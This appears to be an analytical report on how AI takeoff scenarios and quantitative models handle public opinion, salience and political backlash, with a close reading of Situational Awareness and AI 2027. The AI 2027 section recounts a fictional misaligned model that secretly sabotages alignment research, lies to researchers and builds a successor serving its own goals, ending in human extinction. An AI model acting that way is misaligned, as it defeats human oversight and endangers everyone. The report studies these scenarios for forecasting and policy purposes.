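# How AI takeoff and risk scenarios handle domestic politics and public backlash

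## Takeoff scenarios and two questions to ask about their politics

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, a slow one years or decades. Nobody has lived through one, so people explore the idea by writing scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of one possible course of events, with dates, companies, governments and AI systems. The best-known scenarios describe laboratories and officials in great detail, but they differ in how large a role they give to mass politics, meaning political action by large numbers of ordinary people, such as voting, protest, strikes, ballot measures and pressure on representatives.

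### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, and called a takeoff slow if it took decades or longer and fast if it took minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic output instead, and called a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards.

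The two measures can diverge, because AI can improve a great deal inside a laboratory before anything changes outside it. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish when a capability first exists, probably within the company that built it, from when it spreads into products and when it starts to have measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. Most voters cannot see into the laboratory, so if nearly all of a takeoff happened there, the public would have little to react to until it was over.

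The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Several frictions work against this: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take time.

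*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that some version of the loop already operates. The open question is whether it could become strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more compute or more human researchers. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI systems did 1% of its research and development work on their own, under only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether an explosion is possible at all. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth in an explosion can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity at a fixed date.

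The speed of a takeoff matters to politics because rules take time. The political lag is the time between public alarm and when a rule produced by that alarm takes effect. If the lag is two years, the rule can shape most of what follows in a ten-year takeoff, but in an eight-month takeoff it takes effect after the takeoff is over. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and conclude that governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in.

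### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

Writing a scenario forces an author to say what happens next. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project recommends using scenarios to stress-test policy proposals. In one of its own stories, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. It realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology that mostly did not exist, so it went back and added an earlier crash programme to build it. The test also involves checking whether every actor in the story is following its incentives. This applies to voters and candidates for office as much as to laboratories.

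Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a scenario feels more pressing or real to readers than an abstract argument does. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this vividness has drawbacks: a scenario follows one path, doesn't show which details the author is sure of, and can leave both writer and reader too confident in it.

Scenarios also serve different purposes. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, sorts them by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. In writing about AI, these correspond roughly to forecasts, warnings and recommendations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. The same group's *AI 2040*, which Axios reported on in *First look* (July 2026), recommends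 a course of events for governments to follow. A warning describes a possible outcome that readers should want to prevent, even if it is not the most likely one. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) map a range of possibilities, with five scenarios that run from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff.

These types overlap. *AI 2027* is a forecast, but it also serves as a warning: a footnote, quoted in the online exchange *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, expresses the hope that the events it depicts will not happen. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, and that a strong narrative may provoke regulation nobody had predicted.

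How much a scenario needs to say about politics depends on whether it is a forecast, a recommendation or a warning. A forecast that leaves out the public implies that the public will not matter, and that claim should be defensible. A recommendation may assume favorable politics, but it then has to explain what would produce them. A warning can reasonably leave out objectors if its purpose is to show what happens when nobody objects.

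### How public reaction could change the course of AI

For mass politics to alter a takeoff, a chain of things has to happen:

1. AI affects people's lives, for example through layoffs, electricity prices or an accident.
2. Opinion about AI shifts.
3. The issue gains salience, so that it weighs more with voters against other issues.
4. Someone organises the pressure, through a party, a union, a campaign or a ballot measure.
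5. Officials make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
6. The decision changes the pace of AI, or changes who controls it.

Authors often skip the middle of this chain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, for instance, goes from job losses to hardship and then straight to political backlash, even in the optimistic case where the losses are short-lived. That may be right, but someone has to organise the people facing hardship, and those who lose work do not always blame the same culprit.

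*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, starts from estimates that a one-point rise in the unemployment rate lowers the vote share of the US president's party by about one point. It predicts that a populist backlash to AI will begin if unemployment rises by at least two points and there is a clear public narrative blaming AI. The author admits that this threshold is arbitrary. The estimates also come mostly from periods when jobs and growth fell together, whereas AI might destroy jobs while the economy booms. The essay's argument that discontent spreads beyond the people who lose their jobs is more solid. It draws on work by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who found that voters judge the national economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. A layoff can therefore change how neighbours and relatives who still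 have jobs vote.

Public anger can also lead to a law that doesn't affect the pace of AI research. For example, a law that limits how employers use AI to monitor staff may respond to real anger without changing how fast research moves in the leading laboratories.

### Opinion, salience and backlash

An unfavourable poll is evidence only about the second link in the chain, because people can dislike AI and still vote on other issues.

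The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the standard way to express this. A voter compares each politician's position with their own, issue by issue, and the further apart the two are, the less the voter likes the politician. But the issues do not count equally. Issue *j* contributes

*b<sub>j</sub>* × |*S<sub>j</sub>* − *Q<sub>j</sub>*|

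to the voter's dissatisfaction, where *S* is the voter's position, *Q* is the politician's, and *b* is the weight the voter gives the issue. (This is the simplest version, in which distance counts in a straight line.) The weights add up to one, and they are what salience means here.

Suppose a voter is 8 points away from a senator on AI, on a ten-point scale, and gives AI a weight of 0.02. The same voter is only 2 points away on health care but gives it a weight of 0.30. AI contributes 0.16 and health care 0.60, so the smaller disagreement matters almost four times as much. If a wave of layoffs raised the weight on AI to 0.10, its contribution would rise to 0.80, even if the voter's opinion of AI stayed the same. Because the weights sum to one, a war or a banking crisis could lower the weight on AI again, also without changing the voter's opinion of it.

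Salience is hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and Wlezien argues that the answers mix up how much people care about an issue with how badly things are going. For example, Americans named the economy more often when it weakened. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the usual question with one that asks for the most important issue, and got very similar answers. A low ranking for AI in such polls is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because voters may care about AI but not yet have been hurt by it.

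Salience also affects politics outside elections. In an explainer for Good Authority (2024), Alex Kustov and James Dennison note that people who care intensely about an issue are more likely to contact officials, join protests and give money. A small group of these people can defeat a large majority that cares less, which they say partly explains why popular gun-control measures fail in the United States. In AI politics, a few hundred determined residents might stop a data centre even if broad but weak support for regulation produces very little.

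In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht thinks AI was bound to become salient enough for parties to fight over on the way to takeoff, though people working on policy can hasten or delay this. Backlash goes beyond salience and means organised or electoral opposition to AI, its builders or its infrastructure. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* defines backlash more narrowly, as concrete demands for punitive policies. By that standard, it reports anxiety but no backlash yet in the United States in May 2026, and it says much of the resistance to data centres was probably ordinary objection to building nearby. The broader definition is more useful for judging scenarios, because a county that refuses a building permit slows construction there whether its residents fear superintelligence or dislike the noise.

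### Two questions, four answers

Two questions sort the scenarios into four categories by their politics. Do events in the scenario move public opinion? Does that movement change later events? Where a political change is assumed at the outset, the second question applies to that change. The classification is this report's own and does not appear in the scenarios.

| | Politics changes later events | Politics changes nothing afterwards |
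|---|---|---|
| **Events in the scenario move opinion** | Endogenous | One-way response |
| **Events in the scenario do not move opinion** | Exogenous | Absent |

A reader can answer the first question by changing an earlier event, such as halving the layoffs, and asking whether the public in the story would behave differently. To answer the second, the reader can remove the public and check whether the ending still follows. *AI 2027* includes an anti-AI protest in Washington in late 2026. The protest is a response to events, but it does not by itself show whether the public has any influence on the story.

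One invented example is a halt to data-centre building in 2028. In the endogenous version, events in the scenario cause the halt, and the halt affects what happens next. New data centres push up electricity bills during 2027. Residents organise, candidates in the 2028 primaries compete to promise a halt, and several states pass one. Compute then grows more slowly, the next generation of models arrives two years late, and layoffs slow as well, which makes the campaign less intense.

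An author could also simply assume that Congress bans new data centres from January 2028, then work out how the ban affects the laboratories. This treats politics as exogenous. It is a good way to study how much a halt would slow AI, but it does not help readers judge how likely a halt is or whether the next Congress would repeal the ban.

In a one-way version, household bills rise, crowds march for a halt and polls turn sharply against the companies, but Congress does nothing and the data centres open on schedule. The ending would be the same without the paragraph about the marches.

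A scenario leaves out politics if construction stops in 2028 because manufacturers cannot supply enough electrical transformers and laboratories respond by redesigning their training methods to use less compute. The halt matters a great deal to the plot, but the public neither causes it nor reacts to it.

These labels are not judgments of quality. If a takeoff really is over in eight months, a one-way response may be the accurate description. A category deserves suspicion when the author has fallen into it without arguing for it. Sarma and colleagues are open about their choice. They list public backlash among the possible causes of another "AI winter", a long slump in progress, but say they do not develop that scenario in detail.

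The categories also don't specify what the public asks for. *Artificial Debates*, an essay on AI and populism, observes that writers on AI governance have begun to include a backlash in which people call for regulation and checks, which is mild by the standards of democratic politics. An author can make politics fully endogenous and still give voters only demands the author already supports. Real voters might want the companies broken up, the technology banned from their line of work, or control of it handed to a politician who promises to punish somebody.

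## Mathematical models of takeoff

Many takeoff scenarios are based on a quantitative model that turns assumptions about chips, software and research into a curve of AI progress. The equations make it easier to check whether a model includes politics, because anything that affects the curve must appear in them. In the models below, regulation is usually a number that the user sets before the run, and none of the models includes public reaction to what AI does.

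### The growth equation

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a standard growth equation in its economic model, *GATE* (2025). It adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI software, it reads:

*g* = *θ* × *S*<sup>−*φ*</sup> × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup>

- *S* is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that one unit of raw computing delivers.
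- *g* is the growth rate of *S*.
- *R* is research effort.
- *λ* (lambda) is the return on extra effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.
- *φ* (phi) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If *φ* is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same effort.
- *θ* (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

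*GATE* measures research effort in money. Research effort can also be split into labour and compute as *R* = *L*<sup>*α*</sup> × *K*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, where *L* is research labour, *K* is compute and *α* (alpha) is the weight on labour. As long as humans do the research, *L* grows slowly and *φ* slows progress.

The feedback loop appears when AI systems do the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so *L* becomes roughly *S* × *K*. Substituting this into the equation gives:

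*g* = *θ* × *S*<sup>*αλ* − *φ*</sup> × *K*<sup>*λ*</sup>

If compute stays fixed, growth accelerates when *αλ* is greater than *φ*, meaning that the extra research from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With illustrative values of *α* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.8 and *φ* = 0.3, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If *φ* is 0.5 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so growth gradually slows.

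Growing compute can also speed up progress for a while, even when *αλ* is below *φ*, until growth settles at a steady rate. A halt to data-centre building stops *K* from growing. If *αλ* is below *φ*, progress then fades. If *αλ* is above *φ*, the halt slows the takeoff, but progress keeps accelerating on existing chips. How much voters could achieve by blocking construction therefore depends partly on how *αλ* compares with *φ*, which nobody has measured well.

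### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson built an early mathematical model of AI takeoff in 2023, while working for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is raw computing multiplied by software efficiency. The user enters how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much to train one that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was that the first would take 10,000 times as much as the second.

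Two loops then close that gap. As AI becomes more valuable, investors spend more on chips and research, and as AI automates research tasks, research speeds up. In Davidson's simulations, the second loop shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Assuming full automation by 2100, he put the chance of getting from 20% to 100% in under three years at about 50%, and in under one year at about 25%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model, with its original settings, predicted human-level AI in 2040. Newer data on compute and algorithms moves that prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

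Davidson expected AI capability to take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, but actual use to take about ten, partly because workers and organisations facing replacement would try to block deployment. This was a weakly held judgment made outside the model, which measures takeoff by what AI *could* readily do. A union that kept AI out of every hospital in the country would therefore not change the measured takeoff speed. Davidson also mentioned that people might become more worried about AI at the 20% stage and deliberately slow down, but he did not model that worry as a response to anything the AI had done.

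*GATE* also uses a compute gap, but within a model of the world economy. Investment buys compute and research, which automate more tasks. This automation raises output, which pays for more investment. If the gap is 10,000-fold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that humans still did at the start. With its median settings, the model reaches human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

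The "endogenous" in GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) refers to investment. The model has no companies, parties or voters. A single planner makes every investment decision to maximise the long-run consumption of one representative household. Users can choose a setting in which workers whose tasks are automated leave the labour force permanently. But because there is only one household, the model cannot represent backlash from groups that lose while others gain. The current version also has no wages or prices, so it cannot represent a public reaction to falling pay.

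The model includes friction. The cost of adding compute rises steeply with the speed of expansion, since a chip factory takes roughly two years to build, and about 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Users can also cap the size of training runs, tax hardware, or change a parameter called the R&D wedge, *ξ* (xi), which makes research look less rewarding to the planner than it is. These are useful stand-ins for regulation, but they are all exogenous, meaning they are set from outside the model. Even when returns come in higher than expected, the planner carries out the plan it based on the mistaken belief. Epoch AI leaves rules that protect particular occupations, such as lawyers and judges, to future releases.

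GATE's optional uncertainty add-on comes closer to what a model of public opinion would need. Its planner starts with several theories about how much of the economy AI can automate, and changes investment as events rule some of them out. These are an investor's beliefs, but a modeller could represent public opinion in much the same way, as beliefs that respond to events and affect later ones.

### The AI Futures Model

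The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, models what happens inside a laboratory in more detail. Its AI Futures Model takes compute, human research labour and the abilities of AI systems as inputs, and has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, it acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

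A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the one before (the acceleration condition). In this model, whether that happens depends mainly on how quickly research taste improves relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find. Some simulations go from full automation of research to superintelligence in months, while in others progress slows and going further requires more compute.

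In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August 2026 update added a simple calculation based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the level needed at 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and would put the milestone in spring 2028. The full model also accounts for changes in compute and for AI speeding up its own development.

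In October 2026, the model's published medians for the time from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything ranged from 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A takeoff of median length would include at most one regular congressional election, while a 15.5-year takeoff could span several presidencies.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project also made these forecasts conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible". Earlier supplementary material had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but the group admitted that it had not thought much about this and that some forecasters had assumed the opposite. The new condition is clearer, and it means the dates are not predictions of what will happen in a country where elections and courts could slow AI development.

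The same update added an explicit simulation of training runs, so the model can now estimate the effects of policies that cut research compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this to test a rule requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to openly published safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. A constant rule like this adds most of its delay while AI capabilities are still fairly low, but the group would prefer the delay later, when it thinks the danger is greater.

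The proposal also has the government measure AI capabilities and adjust the minimums in response. This feedback rule would depend on a capability index, so it would work the same way however worried the public was. The group assumes that the federal government adopts and enforces the rule, but warns that a government planning to wait before acting might change its mind.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the research organisation METR, also leaves out politics. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. That forecast therefore depends on voters, regulators and local planning boards doing nothing that changes the growth of compute.

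### A model of deliberate restraint

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts restraint at the centre. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that could both pause AI development, drawing on the pause between the United States and China in *AI 2040*. The model measures capability on a scale, *F*, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Its progress law is a close relative of the growth equation:

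speed of progress = *p*(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)<sup>1/2</sup>

Here *K* is total compute, *x* is the share used for capability research, and *p*(*F*) is how productive research is with AI of capability *F*. Productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff, and compute doubles every six months. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only about the last 3.

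The model then assigns each month a chance of catastrophe, which depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving, and which falls as safety knowledge builds up. The full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is about 40% under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

The figures of 18 months, 75% and 40% come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's pacing proposal. The group introduced them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan labels them as scenario inputs and says they are not estimates. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, which makes it circular to cite the paper as evidence that a safety regime would have that effect.

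The paper's own contribution concerns how long a pause can last. Capability stays fixed during a pause, but both countries keep adding compute, so a follower that cheats late catches up faster than one that cheats early. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months two years in. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more inspection, and eventually the inspections cost more than a country gains from the agreement. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start.

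The main example assumes that governments perceive smaller risks than those in the takeoff scenario. When Gan uses the scenario's risks instead, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Lowering the full-speed risk to 25% closes this window almost immediately because pausing then has less benefit.

Gan's model takes compute growth as given and treats each country as a single player with fixed payoffs. Public opinion could enter through those payoffs, one of which is the value a government places on survival, apart from any power it gains by controlling AI. If public alarm doubled that value in both countries, the agreement would hold until about month 31 under Gan's formulas. If alarm doubled it only in the leading country, the date would stay at 18.9 months, because the follower would be just as tempted to cheat as before, so a mass movement confined to the leading country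 could not prolong the pause in this model.

### Adding a political brake

A modeller could add politics with two more equations. The first reduces the compute available for research according to past opposition:

usable compute at time *t* = *K*(*t*) × [1 − *β* × *A*(*t* − *τ*)]

*A* is the strength of organised opposition to AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. *β* (beta) is the share of research compute that opposition would remove at full strength. *τ* (tau) is the political lag, so the effect today depends on how strong the opposition was a time *τ* earlier.

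The second equation says where opposition comes from:

change in *A* = *μ* × *D* − *ν* × *A*

*D* is disruption that people can see, such as layoffs or higher electricity bills. *μ* (mu) is how strongly disruption mobilises people, and *ν* (nu) is how quickly they lose interest.

The four kinds of politics in takeoff scenarios then correspond to settings of the model. If *μ* and *β* are both above zero, politics is endogenous. If only *μ* is above zero, the response is one-way, and people protest without affecting compute. If *μ* is zero but the modeller specifies a path for *A*, politics is exogenous, as when a GATE user caps training runs. If the model has neither term, politics is absent.

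Even a large cut in research compute may slow takeoff less than its size suggests. In Gan's progress law, speed depends on the square root of research compute, and compute keeps growing. Halving research compute lengthens takeoff from 18 months to about 22, and cutting it by nine-tenths lengthens takeoff to about 33. These figures assume that the cut applies from the first day and lasts throughout takeoff, and any lag would reduce the added time.

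The effect of public opposition also depends on its target. Opposition to data centres reduces *K*, while opposition to workplace automation limits how many tasks businesses hand over to AI. In GATE, less workplace automation would slow the whole loop because there would be less output to invest. In the AI Futures Model, the main loop runs inside the laboratory, so a ban on AI in law firms would affect research mostly through lost revenue. The ban could even speed up research for a time if a company used the chips that had served those customers to train new models. The 70% minimum for outside customers is meant to keep chips from being moved to research, so a boycott of AI products and a pacing law could work against each other.

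Restrictions driven by public opposition can also loosen as they take effect. If slower progress means fewer layoffs, opposition fades and the restrictions weaken. How fast progress then resumes depends on whether they limited chip production or only chip use. If they limited only use, unused capacity builds up during the slowdown, and progress may resume faster than before. The AI Futures Project worries that international agreements could leave enough spare compute for a very fast takeoff once they collapse.

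### Why modellers leave the public out

The AI Futures Project gives the clearest reason for leaving slowdowns out of a forecast. It thinks a forecast of what is technically feasible is more informative than one that also guesses how likely various slowdowns are. This is a strong argument. If a single date combines a view about algorithms with one about Congress, a reader who disagrees with the date cannot tell which view to dispute. A technical baseline also shows what a policy would have to slow down.

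Takeoff forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down still don't fully exclude politics. Modellers project compute growth from past trends, which already reflect building permits, subsidies and export controls. Extending those trends assumes that this mix of help and hindrance will continue. Headlines and speeches are also much more likely to include a forecast's median date than the condition "if nobody slows it down".

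Another reason is that modellers have no past takeoff from which to estimate *β* or *μ*. But existing models already include many numbers with the same problem. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Gan includes the values that governments place on survival and on control of AI, while saying that no evidence guides them. Modellers can also guess at a range of values for public opposition and sample from it, as they do for research taste.

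The better version of the data argument is that politics is harder to predict than the technical inputs, and the forecasting record gives this some support. When the AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027* against events, its biggest error was in public salience. The survey it was tracking showed no increase, even though AI seemed much more salient to the group than it had a year earlier. If forecasters can't agree on whether salience has risen, a formula linking it to layoffs will have very wide error bars. That is a good reason to publish a range of results, but a weaker reason to fix the effect at exactly zero, which is also a guess.

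*GATE* offers the more practical defence that including every possible bottleneck would make the model unworkable. Two extra equations would not do that to a model that already tracks labour, capital, chips, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. But a backlash needs people with different interests, and GATE has a single planner and a single household, so modelling a backlash would require rebuilding that part first.

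Modellers could avoid most of these problems by adding a brake as an explicit "what if". Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers underuse AI forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome, and they recommend building forecasts around conditional questions. A modeller could publish the purely technical curve alongside runs with weak, strong and late opposition, without claiming to know which is most likely. Some of those runs should make *β* negative, because a frightened public might demand that its government build powerful AI before a rival does, and opposition to AI companies would then add compute to the race.

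## Situational Awareness and AI 2027: a race decided by officials and laboratories

Unlike a takeoff model, a story about a takeoff has to identify the people who make decisions. In the best-known stories of a fast takeoff, most of these people are laboratory executives and US executive branch officials. The public may be angry throughout and still affect very few of their decisions.

### Situational Awareness

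Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected the US government to start taking artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, seriously and to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he compared this change to the Second World War and the Covid pandemic, when the government seemed inattentive at first and then acted on an enormous scale. In his scenario, the leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

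According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner both calls for and expects a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In his scenario, the wider world also becomes aware of AGI, but the national security state takes control and voters hardly feature.

Aschenbrenner relies on democratic institutions as a safeguard. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes his reassurance that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". Those checks include Congress, the courts and elections, and a government project that began in 2027 or 2028 would overlap with a presidential campaign. Relying on the checks requires knowing what they would do during those months.

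*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner treats AI mainly as a national security issue and does not adequately consider a pause. A pause is one of the simplest demands an alarmed public could make, so an author who gives it little attention has less reason to write about the public.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also makes governments the main players, but expects them to restrain each other. It adapts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Each country has a reason not to seek dominance through AI, because it should expect rivals to sabotage its project. The restraint on an American project comes from rival states, so the argument doesn't depend on what American voters think. *AI 2027* links to the paper in a footnote to a passage in which China fears that the United States will gain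 a permanent lead and considers going to war.

### The public in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and most chapters cover a single month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, by a few months. OpenBrain's models, named Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of the work to build their successors. Co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that an arms race leads both countries to "pursue full automation over public objections".

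The objections begin in late 2026. The table covers them until the story splits into two endings. Net approval is the percentage of people who approve of OpenBrain minus the percentage who disapprove.

| Date in the story | What the public does or thinks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | The Defense Department quietly begins hiring OpenBrain |
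| July 2027 | Net approval of OpenBrain is −35% (25% approve, 60% disapprove) | The president continues to back the company |
| August 2027 | Net approval falls towards −40% | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on beating China |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo sets off a "massive backlash", and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem | Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House tightens its control over OpenBrain |

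The protest has no effect in the scenario. By then AI has begun to take jobs, especially from junior software engineers, but it has also created new ones, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year. AI 2027 mentions further protests in 2027 only in a footnote about how strange the news has become, alongside AIs that claim to be sentient and people who fall in love with AIs.

AI 2027 also leaves out the congressional elections of November 2026, which fall at about the time of the protest. In October 2027 Congress subpoenas administration officials, and many of the legislators who most want to stop AI belong to the opposition party. Because the majority party in each chamber largely controls subpoenas, the scenario implies that either the opposition won a chamber in 2026 or members of the president's own party turned against him, but it doesn't specify which.

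In July 2027 OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap version of its latest model, which works better than the company's typical employee. That month its American competitors, who can see that they are losing, try to slow it down with regulation, but they fail because the president already supports OpenBrain. The White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular, and it tries to manage the discontent with benefits while the race goes on.

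In a footnote to its February 2027 section, AI 2027 explains that the president's support is enough because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. The White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing its competitors. The executive branch is therefore the only institution in the story that can stop OpenBrain, and voters have little influence on its priorities. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list in February because officials see how good Agent-2 is at hacking.

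The memo that leaks in October concerns Agent-4, which is misaligned: its goals differ from those its developers intended. Researchers find signs that it is secretly sabotaging research that could expose its misalignment. A whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns that Agent-4 exists. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to public anger. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

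Most of the sudden change in October has to come from the leak rather than from layoffs. AI now does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, half the rise that *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* set as its threshold for a populist backlash.

The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee, in which government employees join OpenBrain's leaders in managing the company. Public anger is part of the reason, but officials were already nervous about the speed of progress and also worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. They consider replacing its chief executive but back off after intense protests by the company's employees, a concession that the 10,000 marchers in Washington never got.

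### Two votes of 6–4

The committee then has to decide what to do with Agent-4. The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop using it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In November China offers major concessions in return for a pause. The American public mostly supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. By mid-2028 officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. In 2030 an AI designed jointly by American and Chinese systems kills nearly everyone.

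The public reacts to events in this ending but has little influence on them. The backlash helps create the Oversight Committee, but the committee then votes to carry on. By November, most people agree on the story's most important decision, and the president ignores them. Removing the public from the story after October would not change the ending.

In the slowdown ending, public opinion strongly affects the outcome. The committee votes 6–4 the other way, "due to the immense public pressure" and its members' own fears of misalignment. It cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying. The company shuts it down and builds a series of more transparent models, named Safer-1 to Safer-4, and humanity survives.

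The two endings of AI 2027 share the same story up to the vote, including the leak, the poll numbers and the subpoenas, so public pressure alone cannot explain why the votes differ. Two of the committee's ten members have to change sides, and AI 2027 does not show how public pressure would influence them. The members are company leaders and government employees, so they do not face voters themselves. They might fear prosecution, or the president might fear for his party in 2028. Either would plausibly link public anger to the committee's vote, and the scenario would be more useful if it included one.

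AI 2027's authors wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. They then asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control, starting from the same point. This order helps explain why public pressure appears as a cause in the slowdown ending, where the story needed a reason for the committee to stop. The authors don't recommend either course, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

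After the vote in AI 2027's slowdown ending, the public is still angry but divided. Some people want to shut AI down completely, some want to race faster, some call for the government to rescue them, and some blame the government. Congress approves a few payments for displaced workers, similar to those it made during the Covid pandemic.

The president makes the next major decision without Congress. In November 2027 he uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the executive branch emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how this might work. The act lets the executive control how essential supplies are distributed and compel companies to accept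 defence contracts. The government could effectively ban large training runs elsewhere by taking up the necessary compute, without formally nationalising any company.

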